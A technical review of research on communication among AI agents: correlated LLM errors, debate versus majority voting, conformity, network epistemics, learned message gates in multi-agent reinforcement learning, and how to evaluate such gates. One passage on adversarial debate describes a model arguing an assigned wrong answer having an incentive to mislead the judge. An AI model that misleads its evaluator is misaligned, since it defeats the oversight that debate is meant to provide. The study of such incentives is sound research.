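Language models can make the same errors without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

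Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they shared neither. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, agreement between two models gives a recipient weaker evidence than it seems to.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their wrong answers tend to match. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. Both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. If they chose wrong options at random, 94% of the answers they agreed on would be right. That drops to 90% if they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, and it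 would drop further if they tended to fail on the same questions.

Adding a reviewer may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Why debate can lose to a vote

Debates among language models often end in a vote on the agents' final answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a vote on the first answers alone, using teams of five and seven sets of questions. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

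| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Five rounds through a central agent | 66.7 | 56.7 |

Their explanation is a model in which agents influence one another without regard to who is right. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it observed giving that answer, including itself. If the weights add up to $S$, the agent's probability of answering correctly is $p$, and the $n$ agents it observes have an average probability of $\bar p$, then its expected probability after the round is

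$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{S p + n \bar p}{S + n}$$

When $\bar p = p$, this is simply $p$. A particular debate may move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but on average the agent gets no better or worse. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. (The formula also shows what happens in mixed teams, where an agent that is better than its teammates should expect to get worse.)

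Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when the average agent's accuracy stays the same. On a two-option question, five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion makes all five agree and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because the agents now make the same mistakes.

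The model leaves out the reasons that debate is supposed to provide, so a sound argument and a bad one both add 1 to a weight. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a team whose members tell one another facts the others could not have known. It also doesn't easily explain the largest losses, which came in arithmetic. Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 81% as a single agent, but 67% after three rounds of ordinary debate and 43% after two rounds through a central agent.

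Choi and colleagues tested how much a team could gain by keeping the correct answers that appeared during debate. When they prevented agents from changing an answer once it was correct, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. A practical version, in which an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous majority, scored 76.3% after two rounds. That recovered most of the accuracy lost in debate but was no better than voting at the start.

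Debate sometimes beat voting. On medical questions, Qwen agents assigned different professions scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

### Conformity

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten teams of three from a mix of stronger and weaker models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and compared each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8 points. On a broad test of academic knowledge, seven did worse, including a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents that fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics problems, six of the ten improved. Many of the individual changes could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all ten teams did worse on the common-sense questions.

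Agents in the debates were most likely to abandon a right answer when no teammate shared it. That alone doesn't prove conformity, as the title of *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cautions, because even an ideal recipient sometimes gives up a right answer. In the earlier example of three sensors that are each right 70% of the time, an ideal recipient switches from right to wrong in 6.3% of cases and from wrong to right in 14.7%. The agents in the debates, by contrast, switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

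Wynn and colleagues tried telling agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

An agent that gives in may also retain the evidence for its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) had agents complete statements that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, and examined the internal activations of those that yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, the activations still represented the fact behind the agent's first answer, along with the one behind the majority's. Counting votes after such a discussion therefore overstates how many agents the evidence persuaded. In one model, Qwen3.5-4B, agents gave in 8% of the time when they could see their own earlier answer and 89% of the time when they could not, so keeping each agent's first answer in view is a simple precaution.

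Another common remedy is to remove messages from agents with low confidence. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that this can make conformity worse, because the confidence figures are unreliable.

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, measured the effect of individual messages. They call it an "echo chamber" when a message reinforces an error that several agents already share. For each message, they ran the recipient twice, once with the original and once with the message removed or its words shuffled. With Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected an answer and 1.2% introduced an error, so communication helped on average, but with Gemma-3-4B it did harm on average.

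The researchers then kept the altered message but copied in some of the recipient's activations from the run with the original message. This reproduced more than 96% of the changes in answers that the original messages had caused. Activations from a run with a different message reproduced only 41% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen, so the copied activations carry the effect of a particular message, not just the effect of receiving one.

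Meng and colleagues trained a selector that uses these activations to decide which messages, if any, the recipient should keep. On questions that require several facts, the recipient scored 4.4 to 7.2 points higher with the selector than when it always used both available messages. The messages were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that some were better left out.

A second comparison limited every method to the number of tokens that the selector's team wrote. Gemma scored 24.7% alone, 7.2% with debate and 42.9% with the selector. But the limit covered only written tokens, and the selector's recipient must also read every possible combination of messages before choosing one.

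### When agents stop exploring

Sharing accurate evidence can still hurt a team, even when everyone weighs it correctly, by leading them all to make the same choice too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and learns from its own results and those of the colleagues it is linked to. Groups that shared all their results reached agreement faster, but groups with few links were more likely to settle on the better method.

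A two-agent version shows why. An old method succeeds half the time, and a new one succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. Both agents start out 69% confident that the new method is better. They use it as long as their confidence stays above 50%. Once they go back to the old method, they learn nothing more about the new one.

Suppose the new method really is better. Each success multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The starting odds are 2.25, so an agent gives up as soon as it has seen two more failures than successes. An agent working alone eventually gives up with probability $(0.4/0.6)^2 = 4/9$, or 44%.

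If the agents share every result, their beliefs are always identical, so they give up together, with the same 44% probability as a single agent. If they work separately, both give up in only about 20% of cases (44% × 44%). In the other 80%, at least one continues, gathers strong evidence that the new method is better, and can convince the other when they compare results.

Agents that work separately are slower to abandon a new method that is worse. They need an average of 20 trials between them, compared with 10 for agents that share results. Zollman found the same trade-off between speed and reliability in his simulations.

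This is consistent with the proof that free communication cannot hurt an ideal team, because such a team would share everything and still assign one agent to continue testing. Zollman's scientists each choose the method that currently looks best, ignoring what their colleagues could learn from another trial. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) showed that stubborn initial beliefs can also keep both methods in use. But stubborn scientists with few links may disagree indefinitely instead of settling on the better method.

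*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varies the settings and finds that having fewer links helps mainly when learning is hard, that is, when the group is small, each round produces little data, and the two methods are close in quality. With more data or a clearer difference between the methods, a fully connected group rarely goes wrong and gets its answer sooner.

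### Experiments with human groups

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as Swiss crime figures. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some students saw no other answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every individual answer. Seeing others' answers brought the estimates closer together and made the students more confident, but it did not make the group's combined estimate more accurate.

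Whether this counts as harm depends on who uses the estimates. For estimates $x_i$ with average $\bar x$ and a true value $t$,

$$(\bar x - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

The left side is the error of the group's average, and the right side is the average individual error minus the spread of the answers. If the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. In a published reply, Farrell (2011) made this point about the students, whose own estimates had improved. Such an exchange would benefit a team whose members each act on their own estimate, but a team that acts only on the average would send messages and gain nothing.

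Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the group's average can improve too, in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The people with the most accurate first estimates tended to revise them least, so the others moved towards those estimates. In networks with one highly connected person, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. Language-model agents don't reliably hold on to accurate answers. In the debates by Wynn and colleagues, they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

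Having models answer independently first preserves some diversity with little overhead. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) had each language model draft a solution before communicating and limited how much they exchanged afterwards, to keep their answers from becoming too similar. It also found that the best decision method depended on the task. Voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, and requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

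### Messages that make learning harder

In reinforcement learning, messages can also do harm during training. Many methods improve a policy by estimating the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters to earn more reward. Each estimate comes from a limited sample of experience, and if the estimates vary widely, training is slower and less stable.

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study teams in which only the critics exchange messages. The policies never do, so the finished agents act without communicating. The gradient estimate for agent $i$ is

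$$\hat g_i = Q_i(h_i, a_i, m)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's history, $a_i$ its action, $m$ the messages its critic receives and $\pi_i$ its policy. The messages are partly random, so the same histories and actions can produce different Q-values. Suppose the true value is 5 and the critic's estimate is 3 or 7, depending on the message. The average is right, but the variance of the estimate is 4 instead of 0. In general, the extra variance compared with a single central critic that sees everything is

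$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Q_i \mid h, a)\, \|\nabla \log \pi_i\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ and $a$ are the histories and actions of the whole team. This can't be negative, which is the first theorem in the paper.

The theorem doesn't compare critics that communicate with critics that don't. But earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that a central critic gives at least as much variance as critics that see only their own agent's history. Together with the theorem, this suggests that communication adds variance. In the experiments, however, one of the two communicating methods had more variable gradients than MAPPO, a standard method with a central critic, on only three of six tasks.

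The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the Q-value, so that the gradient depends on how an action compares with the alternatives. The baseline may depend on the messages but not on the action, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Zhu and colleagues combined this with a penalty that keeps each policy close to the actions its critic scores highly. Together, the two changes made gradients less variable on every task and raised the win rates of both methods on all four StarCraft maps. The penalty contributed to the gains on most tasks, so lower variance explains only part of the improvement.

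Redundant messages cause a different problem, because the recipient has to pick out the useful content. In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) randomly set parts of the recipients' combined message vectors to zero in trained StarCraft teams. Some of the altered teams did better than the original, even in a system that already filtered messages before sending them. With many random trials, a few would beat the original by luck, so this test alone is only suggestive.

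Tests of their remedy, DRMAC, provide stronger evidence. During training, one part of DRMAC discourages redundancy between components of the combined vector. Another part learns to weight each component according to what the recipient observes. Adding DRMAC to three communicating systems raised their win rates from 80% to 92%, from 73% to 81% and from 62% to 75%. On one map, removing either part lowered performance.

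### Conflicting interests

The agents so far have shared a goal, but if their interests differ, a truthful message can hurt its sender. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for an item and the seller would accept 60. If neither knows the other's limit, they might agree on 80, which leaves the buyer 20 better off. If the buyer truthfully reveals its limit, the seller can hold out for 99. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar incentive in debates where two models must argue for opposite answers before a judge. The model assigned the wrong answer loses if it admits the decisive fact, so it has a reason to mislead. The researchers prove that one possible outcome is that the messages carry no information about the answer, so even an ideal judge gains nothing from them. With a real judge, debate can make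 the result worse. In a test of finding errors in another model's work, this kind of debate scored 62.1, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0.

### Conditions that favour sharing

In the same study, Chen and colleagues calculated how much two models could gain from each other if a judge always sided with whichever was right. Depending on the models and the task, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Models from different companies tended to complement each other most.

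To capture some of this gain, the researchers changed the debaters' instructions. Each debater had to supply evidence the other had missed, concede good points and look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checked that quotations matched the source exactly, and the models debated only if their first answers differed. These are the average scores over ten runs, with a debate aimed at consensus for comparison:

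| GPT-4o-mini's partner | GPT-4o-mini alone | Consensus debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, similar ability | 81.0 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral Small, weaker | 81.0 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Collaboration helped when the two models were about equally good, and each model gained mostly on the tasks where its partner was stronger. It also beat repeated answers from one model using the same number of tokens. GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with a much weaker partner, so the judge still gave bad arguments too much weight.

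The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the F2 score penalizes missed errors much more than false alarms. If half of the work contained errors, a checker that flagged everything would score 83.3. In a separate single run, a more balanced score rose by 1.4 points over the better model alone, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from flagging more.

Sharing can help much more when agents hold different facts. In HiddenBench, most teams could not succeed without pooling what they knew, although adding rounds or members did not reliably help. An agent that knows where each fact came from can avoid counting it twice, and an agent that knows how reliable each teammate is can avoid being swayed by a confident but weaker teammate.

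The best time to share depends on what the agents do between exchanges. In the experiments by Gazzaev and colleagues, one late exchange worked better when each agent could interpret its own evidence, but agents had to talk earlier when one needed the other's answer to continue. Agents that are still exploring, like the two testing a new method, may do best if they work separately for a while and then compare all their findings.

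## Deciding during a task whether to send

Even a team whose channel pays for itself on average can gain by deciding on each occasion whether to send. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, adapt Howard's value of information to this decision. In their model, each agent sees only its own state and cannot affect the other's, but the team earns extra reward for certain combinations of states. If either agent chooses to communicate, both reveal their states and the team pays a cost $C$ once. For agent $i$, the value of communicating now is

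$$\text{VoC}(s_i) = \sum_{s_j} \Pr(s_j)\,\big[V^*(s_i, s_j) - C - V(s_i, s_j)\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's own state, and $\Pr(s_j)$ is its belief about the other agent's state, given what they last told each other and how long ago. $V$ is the expected reward if both agents keep their current plans, and $V^*$ is the expected reward if they replan knowing both states.

Suppose two rovers are collecting rock samples. Rover 1 has just collected one, which is equally likely to be class A or class B. Rover 2 is on its way to a site with an A but could go to a site with a B instead. The team earns 12 points if the samples match and 2 if they don't.

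If rover 1 has a B, it knows that silence will leave the team with 2 points instead of 12, so it values communicating at $10 - C$. Rover 2 doesn't know what rover 1 found. It sees only an even chance that communicating will change its plan, so it values communicating at $5 - C$.

If each rover communicates whenever its own value is positive, rover 2 always communicates at any cost below 5, and the team averages $12 - C$ points. When the cost is just below 5, the average is about 7 points, the same as with no communication. Above 5, rover 2 stops communicating, and rover 1 communicates only when it has a B. The team's average then jumps to about 9.5, despite the higher cost.

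### Errors from judging each message alone

The jump occurs because rover 2 ignores that rover 1 would call if it had a B. Becker and colleagues illustrate the inference it misses with Bob, who starts cooking while Alice goes to buy ingredients. Bob doesn't need to keep phoning to ask whether the shop has run out, because Alice would call if it had. Rover 2 can likewise infer from rover 1's silence that the sample is an A.

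This kind of error can make communication worse than silence. Becker and colleagues use a table with the first agent's possible states as rows and the second agent's as columns. Each entry is the net gain from communicating in that pair of states, multiplied by the pair's probability. In their example, one row adds up to 2 and one column adds up to 1, so each agent decides to communicate when it is in that state. But the row and column share an entry, which both agents have counted. The team's total gain is −1, so the shared entry must be 4 (2 + 1 − 4 = −1). The team would gain 2 if only the first agent communicated and 0 if neither did.

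Choosing both agents' rules together and counting each table entry once corrects this error. Finding the best pair of rules takes exponential time in the size of the table, so Becker and colleagues suggest improving one agent's rule at a time until neither agent can do better by changing its rule alone. This is much faster but may miss the best pair.

The basic formula also assumes that now is the only chance to communicate. An agent may do better to wait, because it might soon learn that it has nothing useful to say. The value of waiting one step is

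$$\text{VoC}_{\text{delay}}(s_i) = \sum_{s_i'} \Pr(s_i' \mid s_i)\, \max\big(0,\; \text{VoC}(s_i')\big)$$

where $s_i'$ is the agent's next state. The agent now communicates only if doing so has a positive value and is better than waiting. In an example where useful news could arrive at either of two points, this halved the average number of communications, from 1 to 0.5 per run, without lowering the reward.

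Becker and colleagues' Model-Lookahead method combines both corrections and looks several steps ahead. They tested it on a rover problem with six time steps and limited batteries. It scored higher than the basic rule, and its score fell smoothly as the cost of communication rose. Without lookahead, the new method took 50% longer to plan than the basic rule, which took about 11 seconds.

The basic rule also led to too much communication in a task where two satellites earned a large bonus for scanning a site at the same time. After its first scan, one satellite would contact the other, although this was useful only if the other had finished early. Model-Lookahead did better except when communication was free or never useful.

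Even looking ahead to the end of the task does not guarantee the best result, because the agents choose their movements as if they will never communicate again. They may therefore avoid plans that would work only with close coordination later. The method also needs a complete model of the task, which agents often lack.

### Gates that learn from reward

A gate can instead learn from experience. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) adds one to CommNet, in which agents receive an average of the others' hidden states. In the resulting system, IC3Net, a small network reads each agent's hidden state and chooses whether to send it. Training makes a choice more likely if the agent's own reward is high afterwards.

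In one test, predators searched a grid for stationary prey. The prey could also send messages, and it earned reward until a predator reached it. It learned to stay silent. Predators that benefited from one another's success sent messages almost all the time, while competing predators sent them rarely and mostly before reaching the prey.

The reward did not penalize sending messages, so these gates learned when a message would hurt its sender, but not when its benefit justified the communication it used. Singh and colleagues suggest leaving the gate open in cooperative tasks, since communication almost always helps there and training is faster without a gate to learn.

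In a traffic task, cars crossing a junction could not see one another, and IC3Net's gate was always open. On the medium version, IC3Net's cars succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for CommNet's. Choosing when to send cannot explain this improvement. IC3Net also differs from CommNet by rewarding agents individually, and Singh and colleagues credit that change. On the largest predator grid, where the gate was active, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps and CommNet 76.5, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the gate from that of the individual rewards.

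### Asking when the best actions are close

*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) uses a fixed rule instead of a learned gate. An agent first calculates a Q-value for each action from its own observations. If the highest value exceeds the second highest by at least a set threshold, the agent acts without asking its teammates. Otherwise, it asks them for help. For example, if the values are 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8 and the threshold is 1, the agent acts alone because the difference between the top two is 2.2.

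A reply contains one number for each action, which the recipient adds to its own Q-values. If all the numbers are equal, they shift every Q-value by the same amount and cannot change which action the recipient chooses. Teammates therefore reply only if the variance of their numbers is high enough. Training also penalizes variance, to discourage agents from varying the numbers when it doesn't help.

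On six StarCraft maps, between 4% and 36% of possible agent pairs communicated at each step. SchedNet, an earlier system that lets a fixed number of agents broadcast, used 33% to 67%. Teams using the rule matched or beat teams that always communicated, and both did better than teams without communication. In a navigation task where 9% of pairs communicated, the agents finished closer to their destinations than agents that always communicated (2.69 compared with 2.99), with about the same number of collisions.

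These are good results for so little communication, but the always-communicating team also trained without the penalty on variance, so some of the difference may come from cleaner messages rather than better timing.

The best action's lead over the second-best is also only a rough guide to the value of requesting a report. In the earlier example with two routes, the recipient expects 7 points from the risky route and 4 from the safe one. With a threshold of 1, it would not request a report because the lead is 3, even though a truthful report is worth 1.2 points. Like VIL2C's stopping rule, the threshold rule also leads to needless requests when two actions are equally good.

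### Sending when the last message is out of date

A sender can also decide without knowing anything new about the recipient. In *Robust Event-Driven Interactions in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Jarne Ornia and Mazo, 2022), each agent compares its current state with the one it last reported. It sends an update only if the difference exceeds a tolerance calculated before the task starts. Engineers call this event-triggered communication.

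Let $x$ be the last reported state of the whole team and $\Pi^*(x)$ the best joint action in that state. The tolerance is the largest distance $d$ for which

$$Q^*(x', \Pi^*(x)) \;\ge\; V^*(x') - \alpha \qquad \text{for every state } x' \text{ within } d \text{ of } x$$

So if the true state is anywhere within that distance, acting on the old information costs at most $\alpha$ at that step. Silence is informative here too, since it tells teammates that the sender is still within its tolerance. Over the whole task, the expected loss is at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. (The paper prints $\alpha\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, but its proof adds up $\alpha + \alpha\gamma + \alpha\gamma^2 + \dots$, which gives the slightly larger figure.)

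Jarne Ornia and Mazo tested this with two predators that had to catch prey by moving onto its square at the same moment. Each predator could see the prey but not its partner. The rewards below are discounted totals over a run of 100 games:

| Allowed loss $\alpha$ | Reward | Messages per game | Messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always send) | 2.72 | 21.49 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.72 | 19.13 | 1.78 |
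| 0.5 | 1.62 | 16.75 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 14.49 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 14.33 | 0.96 |

The predators could drop 11% of their messages without losing any reward, but dropping 22% reduced their reward by 40%. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.6 barely reduced the number of messages per game any further, because badly coordinated predators took longer to catch the prey and so had more steps on which to send.

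Going from 0.4 to 0.5 saves 0.43 messages per step and lowers the reward by 1.10. With messages discounted at the same rate as rewards ($\gamma = 0.97$), this is worthwhile only if each message costs more than about 0.08.

The guarantee is much too loose to help with this choice. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it allows a loss of 16.7, but the actual loss was 1.1. The guarantee is loose partly because the tolerance must be safe for every nearby state, including states the team could never reach. The method also requires the best Q-values for the whole team in advance, which is practical only for small problems.

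### Sending when beliefs diverge

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a rule based on disagreement. An extra network layer turns each agent's hidden state into probabilities over eight categories. The paper treats these as the agent's belief, although nobody specifies what the categories mean. Agent $i$ sends to agent $j$ if

$$D\big(b_{t-1}^i \,\|\, b_{t-1}^j\big) > \epsilon$$

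where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $b_{t-1}$ is a belief from the previous step and $\epsilon$ is a fixed threshold.

An agent can send a message only when its beliefs diverge enough from its partner's, based on the idea that agents with similar beliefs have little to tell each other. However, disagreement doesn't show which agent has the useful evidence. Suppose one predator has found the prey and gives a probability of 0.93 to one category and 0.01 to each of the other seven, while its partner gives all eight the same probability. The divergence is 1.69 nats from the informed predator to its partner and 1.96 nats in the other direction, so with a threshold of 1.8, only the uninformed predator would send a message.

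Kaman compared the rule with IC3Net on a small grid with five predators, a large grid with ten, and a task where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks:

| Gate | Small grid, success | Large grid, success | Landmarks, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 88.6% | 31% | −230.1 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 86.4% | 28% | |
| $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 84.7% | 35% | |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 87.4% | 42% | −237.5 |
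| $\epsilon = 1$ | 86.9% | 35% | −218.3 |
| $\epsilon = 2$ | | | −219.5 |
| $\epsilon = 5$ | | | −221.8 |
| $\epsilon = 10$ | | | −224.9 |

On the small grid, the rule had no advantage at any threshold. On the large grid, a threshold of 0.5 raised success from 31% to 42%. Kaman suggests that disagreement is a better signal when agents see a smaller part of their surroundings.

The evidence for this gain is weak. Each method had five training runs, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0 to 22 points, and 0.5 was the best of four thresholds tried on the same task. The predators needed 73.8 steps on average, compared with 75.3 for IC3Net, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kaman's version of IC3Net also took many more steps than the original, which needed 52.4. Kaman attributes this to tuning that Singh and colleagues did not report.

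At a threshold of 0.5, agents eventually sent about 38% of possible messages. IC3Net sent fewer, so the new rule may have done better by sending more instead of choosing better moments. Kaman also argues that the rule makes communication steadier during training, but IC3Net's sending rate varied less by the paper's own measure (a standard deviation of 0.146, compared with 0.171 for the new rule).

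On the landmark task, a threshold of 1 improved the reward by 12 points over IC3Net, even though the gate was always open at every threshold. Kaman concludes that the belief layer itself helps agents form better internal representations. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because the layer's output goes only to the gate and the gate passes no training signal back, so the layer has no apparent way to influence the agents' actions.

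If the gate never closed, changing the threshold should also have made no difference, yet the average rewards ranged from −237.5 to −218.3. Variation between training runs might explain some of this range, since most thresholds had only three runs. An open gate could also help by itself, as Singh and colleagues found in cooperative tasks, but that would not explain why a threshold of 0.5 didn't beat IC3Net.

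The paper also contradicts itself about the first step. All agents start with the same uniform belief, so the divergence between them is zero and under the paper's rule none of them should send. But the paper says they all communicate at that step. The program may therefore differ from the written rule, which could also explain why the gate stayed open even at a threshold of 10.

A further problem in practice is that agents must exchange beliefs before they can compare them. Using beliefs from the previous step doesn't remove this need, because an agent can't see its teammate's earlier beliefs either. A simulator can read both beliefs directly, but separate robots would have to send them.

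Each belief contains eight numbers, while a full message contains 128. Sending beliefs at every step and full messages 38% of the time would take about 44% of the bandwidth of always sending full messages. That is still a large saving if the cost of a message depends on its length. If each transmission has a fixed cost or delay, the saving could disappear, because every agent would transmit something at every step.

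### Language models that decide whether to ask

Without a gate, language models differ widely in how readily they communicate. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave groups of five agents a message board but no instructions to use it. Agents running on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus never posted, while those on Sol and Astra posted more often than most others.

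Agents can learn to vary how much they communicate. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), agents were trained to choose among several ways of communicating. They broadcast more on tasks where each agent could contribute different information, and tended to switch the other agents off when one agent's view was enough. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) used 112,000 tokens on a test of academic knowledge, 15% more than a single agent, while other multi-agent methods used 471,000 to 2.71 million.

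Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take a more explicit approach to a related decision, whether a language-model agent should ask a user a question before acting. The agent works through these steps:

1. It estimates a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers.
3. It predicts how likely each answer is, revises its probabilities for each one and finds the action that would then be best.
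4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts immediately if none has a positive net value.

The formula is the same as the one for the net value of a message, except that a language model supplies all the estimates. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

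Confidence alone doesn't account for what is at stake. In one illustration, a correct animal guess was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The agent stopped asking about the animal after eight questions, although it was only 55% confident. It was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, but it kept asking and found the right one after thirteen.

The next table shows scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash on a mix of animal games and diagnoses, at five prices per question. Dong and colleagues tuned the alternatives separately for each price, while their own method needed no tuning:

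| Price per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never ask) | −0.96 |

The method did best at the three lower prices and lost at the two higher ones. With accurate estimates, an agent would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it would do no worse than by never asking. The score of −0.96 in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions, although bad luck could also explain it. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals.

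An agent could use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a teammate. The calculation would then have to account for the teammate's reply and the computation needed to evaluate the questions, including those the agent never asks. Dong and colleagues account only for the user's effort.

Asking first can make the reply much shorter, as Chu and Shen found when the holder of a manual needed to send only the relevant entry. But an agent can't evaluate a question it never thinks of, and agents in HiddenBench had little reason to ask about their teammates' facts because they did not know those facts differed from their own. Teammates may also volunteer information, which brings back the problem of Alice and Bob.

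An agent can also err by looking only one question ahead. In the three-sensor example, one teammate's report alone never improves the recipient's decision, but two reports together raise its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. An agent that evaluates one question at a time would give each report a value of zero and never ask for either. If a correct decision earns 100 points, asking for both would raise the expected score as long as each report deducts less than 4.2 points.

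Coarse estimates are also a risk. The variant in *Prospective Interpretation Risk* that never asked a question adapted Dong and colleagues' method.

### How to test a gate

A gate needs to beat three simple alternatives: always sending, never sending, and sending at random at the same average rate. In the route example, the teammate sees whether the risky route is clear, and the best gate sends a message only when the route is blocked, which happens on 30% of trips. The random gate also sends a truthful report on 30% of trips, but regardless of whether the route is blocked, so the recipient learns nothing when no message arrives.

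| Gate | Messages per trip | Gain before cost | Net at 1 per message | Net at 2 per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always send | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Random | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Only when blocked | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At a price of 2, even the random gate beats always sending, because it sends less. So beating always sending doesn't show that a gate chooses well. The 0.84-point gap between the last two rows is the benefit of choosing the right trips. A gate must still be compared with never sending, because it can choose better than chance even if every message it sends is worth less than its price.

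*Prospective Interpretation Risk* includes all three controls in its test of when a sender should ask about its recipient. The score below is the share of messages that the recipient interpreted correctly, minus 0.001 for each question:

| Rule | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 0.9616 |
| Always ask | 100% | 0.9610 |
| Ask at random | 20% | 0.9614 |
| Ask by expected value | 20% | 0.9619 |

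Asking at random and asking constantly both did worse than never asking. The value-based rule did better than never asking, so it chose useful times to ask, but the gain was tiny.

Other comparisons leave out the random control or change several things at once. The tests of T2MAC's selector, for example, had no random gate. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a gate for language-model teams with a random method that always sends a message and chooses only the recipient at random. A difference between the two could come from how often agents send, when they send or whom they send to.

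A trained gate may also settle into always or never sending, which can be detected by measuring how often it sends. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) reports how often its gates write to a shared memory and confirms that the rate stays between these extremes. A gate that sends at random would also pass this check, so passing doesn't show that a gate is good.

If the real gate sends mostly at the start of a task, a random gate that sends throughout will differ from it in timing as well as in its use of the agent's observations. One solution is to reuse in each episode the sequence of send and silence decisions from another. This keeps the timing but breaks the link with what the agent has observed.

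Replacing the real gate with a random one after training can also exaggerate the real gate's benefit. A recipient that has learned to treat silence as a sign that all is well will make mistakes when the silence is random. Researchers should therefore also train a separate team with the random gate from the start, using as many runs and as much tuning as for the original. They should count every request and exchanged belief as communication.
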